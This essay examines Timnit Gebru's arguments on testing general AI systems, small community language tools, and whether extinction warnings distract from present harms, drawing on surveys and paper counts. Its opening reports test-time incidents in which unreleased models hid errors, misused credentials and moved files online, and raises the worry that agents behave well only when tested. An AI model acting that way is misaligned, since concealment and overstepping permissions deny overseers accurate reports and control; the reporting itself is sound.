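Some of the misbehaviour happened during testing. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* described six cases from the training and evaluation of unreleased models, which hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online. A developer would rather find such behaviour before release, but an agent that moves files online may do damage outside the test. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio, writing with others in Science, argued that governance should address the prospect of AI systems "that cannot be safely tested". They worry that a very capable agent might behave well only during tests, while Gebru objects that nobody has said what the system is for. Both concerns are reasons to doubt that tests can be relied on, and Gebru's side of the field is not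 alone in this doubt, since Bengio is among the best-known researchers warning of catastrophe from AI.

The third step of Gebru's argument is too strong, because developers can test general systems for particular faults, as OpenAI did. It is still true that no available set of tests can show that a general system is safe for whatever its users may try. Whether that is a reason not to build one depends on the fourth step, a judgement about acceptable risk. Someone who would release a general model for a few supervised uses can accept everything Gebru says about testing and still reject her conclusion. Her objection is much stronger against selling the same model to everyone for every purpose, which is closer to what the companies do.

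### What progress in mathematics changes

Gebru also doubts that the systems work well. This is separate from whether they can be tested, since even a brilliant system could be untestable. In 2026 she spoke of "faulty, unreliable systems", and in *Frugal AI* she said that people had decided to build a "machine god" and then claimed to be doing it.

These remarks are hard to reconcile with AI's contributions the same year to proofs of major open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November.

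"Machine god" still works as a joke about the companies' ambitions, and nobody has built an all-knowing machine. But the phrase has failed as a reason to dismiss the idea that AI could surpass experts, at least in mathematics. Later events have also undercut her remark in February that what is happening in the United States "is not innovation."

Her description "faulty, unreliable" is easier to defend, because a model can become more capable without becoming more reliable, as GPT-6.1 Astra showed. Her complaint that giant models produce "subpar tools for many people around the world" also still applies. It is largely about languages with little text online, and a mathematical proof is not evidence of how well a model works in those languages. Progress of this kind also doesn't answer her objections to the cost of the models or the use of other people's data, which go back to "Stochastic Parrots".

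The argument about testing still holds. If anything, it matters more as models improve, since people will give a capable system more work and check less of it. Mathematicians can use a model they don't trust, because a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it and a computer can often check it line by line. Few other jobs have such a check. A general model doing mathematics is an unscoped system with a perfectly defined task, so it fits Gebru's engineering principle but is hard to reconcile with her conclusion.

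### Small tools and who runs them

Gebru wants tools for particular tasks, built by people who know where the tools will be used. Her favourite example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that collects recordings and text to revive the Māori language. She says people are keen to contribute because they share the purpose. When an American company asked to license the data, Te Hiku refused, saying its work had to serve Māori people first. Gebru says it added that the people who had beaten the language out of its speakers' grandparents now wanted to sell it back as a service.

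She also works with Lesan and Ghana NLP, which build tools for Ethiopian and Ghanaian languages respectively. Both told her that big companies' announcements hurt them even before anyone had compared the products. When Meta presented a model that it said could translate 200 languages, 55 of them African, potential investors told small groups to close, saying Meta had solved the problem. Customers asked the groups to come back when they covered more languages, although the groups' advantage was knowing one place well.

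Gebru proposes that the groups form a federation. They would share data and offer customers a single interface, so a buyer who needed both Ghanaian and Ethiopian languages would not have to deal with each group separately. They could also share computers. DAIR is building its own cluster for about $400,000, and she says equivalent cloud services would cost almost $2 million a year. If those figures are right, the cluster would pay for itself in under three months of full use, not counting electricity and staff.

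By proposing a federation, Gebru in a way concedes something to her opponents, because customers do want one product that covers many needs. The federation would meet that demand while letting each group control its own data and test its tool on its own language. This seems the most promising part of the plan. It is still a proposal, though, and Gebru gives no figures comparing the small groups' tools with the best large models.

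Tools like these could replace general models where the task stays the same and someone can tell whether the result is good, as in transcription, translation between known languages, or looking for tumours in scans. They suit communities that care as much about who owns the data as about how well the tool performs. They would be a poor substitute where nobody knows in advance what the work will require, as in research on open problems. They also would not help much with the odd jobs people now bring to chatbots, such as a letter to a landlord followed by a spreadsheet formula, because nobody would pay to build a separate tool for each.

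Gebru would probably not count this as a failure. In *Frugal AI*, she asked, "Why do we need chatbots?" and said that building a ChatGPT with fewer resources would be the wrong aim. Many of the more than a billion people who use AI could answer her question, and her alternative would have to compensate them for what they would lose.

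## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms, and how have researchers responded?

Gebru objects to warnings about AGI as well as to attempts to build it. She argues that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI already harms, such as exploited data workers, people who suffer from biased decisions, and communities that bear the environmental costs. She also argues that AI companies use such talk to escape liability and to shape regulation in their own favour (regulatory capture). Either claim could be true without the other, because a warning's effect on lawmakers need not depend on whether it is sincere.

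### The pause letter

Gebru had already criticized effective altruism's influence in her Wired essay, but the dispute reached a much wider public in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risks. The letter, which collected more than 31,000 signatures, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace them. It cited "Stochastic Parrots" for its opening claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks.

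Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, the paper's listed authors, replied to the letter within days. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They thought dwelling on an imagined utopia or apocalypse was dangerous because doing so exaggerates what the systems can do and shifts responsibility from the builders to the machines. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations", and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring active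 harms a "privilege". Reuters noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

The two sides were closer on policy than the tone of the reply suggests. The letter also raised propaganda and job losses, and it called for independent audits, new regulators and liability for harm caused by AI. Gebru and her co-authors objected mainly to the emphasis, so the strength of their objection depends largely on whether that emphasis has the effect they feared.

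### Does it change what people worry about?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's texts presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's as a source of immediate harm, and the third's as a benefit. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style.

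Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table gives the main effects of reading about existential risk. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected probability |
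|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
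| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but mostly did not make them take present harms less seriously. The one exception was in the May experiment, where the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42, as the distraction claim predicts. That fall just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In June, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

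This is good evidence against the simple claim that frightened readers forget about bias, but weaker evidence against what Gebru says. Participants read five headlines once, while she complains of years of campaigning. They could also rate every risk highly without having to choose between them, whereas a foundation can spend a grant only once and a legislature has a limited number of sitting days. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on people's tendency to see language models as human, similarly accepts that the experiments count against the idea that individuals are distracted, but treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as an open question.

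Extinction may not hold the public's attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people, and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, while concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a tactical reason to talk about nearer harms.

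### Research, money and lawmakers' time

The best figures on research come from *Whose Safety?*, by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, who accept Gebru and Torres's critique. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 34 (0.5% of the year's total) to 1,282 (6.4%). Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed at roughly 5% to 7%, so safety did not grow at the expense of ethics across the ten conferences. At the machine learning and language conferences, which published nearly all the papers, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%. Nobody can tell from these counts what the new safety researchers would otherwise have studied.

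The breakdown by subject counts against the distraction claim. Of 4,226 ethics papers, only 58 were mainly about labour and data work, and 33 about environmental and societal impact. These are among the harms Gebru stresses most, yet researchers who had already chosen ethics mostly worked on fairness and privacy. Competition from safety research is therefore unlikely to be the main reason these harms are neglected.

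Little of the safety research is about catastrophe either. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers deal mainly with controlling AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training make up 72% of the research.

Silva and Oduro's narrower complaint about safety research has better support. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and no safety abstract mentions Black communities. Part of this gap comes from their definitions, which count most work on social bias as ethics. But they also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focus on race, however they were classified, and found that only three described racial harm in terms of safety.

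There is much less evidence about funding. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, report that AI ethics organisations have continued to receive funding, but they rely on a 2023 analysis and don't compare the totals for ethics and safety. They also reject the idea that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment, arguing that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer.

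Swoboda and colleagues observe that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. That example is weaker now, because in 2025 California and New York both adopted measures on catastrophic risk, which *Whose Safety?* cites as evidence that political priorities have shifted. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

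The companies' own safety policies show the most lopsided priorities. *Whose Safety?* reports that these policies typically commit a developer to act if a model could escape human control or help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Most have no equivalent commitment for racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's policies do cover discriminatory outcomes. Some prominent figures also openly rank extinction above other dangers. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has said that other issues "cease to even matter" once everyone is extinct. This is evidence of unequal attention, but companies had commercial reasons not to write rules on discrimination and might not have written them even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

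### Do companies use the warnings to shape the rules?

In "The TESCREAL Bundle", Gebru and Torres write that the movement to build AGI uses the language of safety to "evade accountability". Gebru was more specific in an October 2026 interview, saying that Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic market their systems as "all-knowing" while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" (quoted in Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). She says they do this to avoid being "liable through existing laws". She told Duran that the executives' coded message is that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if they don't.

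An agreement signed two days before the October interview fits this account well. On 29 September, Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and other executives joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards. Leaders who had called AI a danger to humanity made promises that the law does not require them to keep. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An outside audit goes beyond self-policing, but a company that hires its own auditor keeps a good deal of control.

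The industry obtained lenient terms in the accord, but the accord doesn't show that fear of extinction was the reason. In the remarks Goodman reproduces, Trump boasted of America's lead and said the industry might prove bigger than the Industrial Revolution. With that outlook, he could well have offered a voluntary deal without any talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues point out that industries facing regulation, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the dangers of their products. A company that tells governments its product might kill everyone risks inviting regulation.

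The American government's treatment of Anthropic does not fit Gebru's account well. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the government's new powers over releases as licensing in practice. A captured regulator would be unlikely to take a leading company's best products off the market. Gebru could reply that the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks and that the order did not help anyone with a claim for damages. Licensing may also favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. Even so, the withdrawal is hard to describe as self-regulation, because the government imposed it.

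Her account also leaves out people who warn of extinction but have no AI product to sell. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal who founded the non-profit Evitable, called for regulation and moratoriums in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026), saying, "We just don't know how to build it safely." More than 134,000 people have signed a 2025 statement, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban would block the plans of the companies that Gebru accuses of spreading fear of extinction.

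The executives may be sincere as well. Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for international standards on 23 September 2026. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. In Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026), he granted that there were reasons to be cynical about the chief executives but thought they truly feared losing control of the technology. The charge of capture could still hold if they are sincere, because someone can believe in a danger and still prefer rules that suit their company. Within a week of the Security Council meeting, both men's companies had joined the voluntary accord.

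Gebru's explanation of the executives' motives is sometimes too flexible to test. She told Duran that the companies had been amplifying the rhetoric ahead of their share listings and to win defence contracts. She then said they were using it as an excuse not to list. If the same motive can explain either decision, a company's choice to list or not is no evidence for that motive.

### How the two research communities have responded

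Critics of the industry have taken up both of Gebru's claims. The journalist Paris Marx repeated the distraction claim in *Regulation Should Target AI's Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities* (Goodman, 2026). Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, argued in Truthout the day before the White House signing that company leaders were exploiting fear to lobby for regulations that suited them. Unlike most of Gebru's supporters, Silva and Oduro collected data.

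On the safety side, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes from Hoes and Gilardi's experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi claim less. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, and Gilardi said the public debate should not be "either-or". The February experiment gives slight support to the post's broader idea that worries about AI tend to go together, because headlines about extinction also raised ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm.

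Other researchers reject the choice between the two communities. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) worry that equating safety with preventing extinction drives away people who doubt predictions of extinction but would support safety measures. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, followed references from eleven influential papers, and kept 383 of nearly 2,800 papers. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, the category that includes existential risk.

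This shows that much research labelled as safety is ordinary engineering. It is weaker evidence about the community Gebru criticises, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search terms included "robust" and their review left out forums such as LessWrong. Their search also ended in November 2023. Silva and Oduro put general work on robustness in a separate category, which is one reason the two papers' accounts of the field differ so much.

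Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, searched them for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. They then mapped co-authorships, leaving out authors with a single paper. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were within one community. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

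The division is probably real, but 83.1% overstates it. Roytburg and Miller label authors according to their papers, so co-authors tend to receive the same label automatically. Just over half of the authors in the network also had records that mixed terms from both lists. Roytburg and Miller warn that contact between the communities depends on a few "bridge" authors, since the best-connected 1% lie on 58% of the shortest paths between them. The figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration is unrelated to the split between safety and ethics.

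Roytburg and Miller attribute the split partly to the distraction argument, for which they cite Gebru, and partly to engineers' complaint that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. The engineers' complaint resembles Gebru's objection to AGI. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference tracks and shared tests, such as one that requires a model to both resist attacks and treat groups fairly.

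Liability may be an easier place to start. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns against superintelligence, told Canadian members of parliament that addressing present and future dangers should not be "one or the other", according to openparliament.ca. He wants existing legislation to make companies liable for current harms, which is very close to what Gebru asks for.
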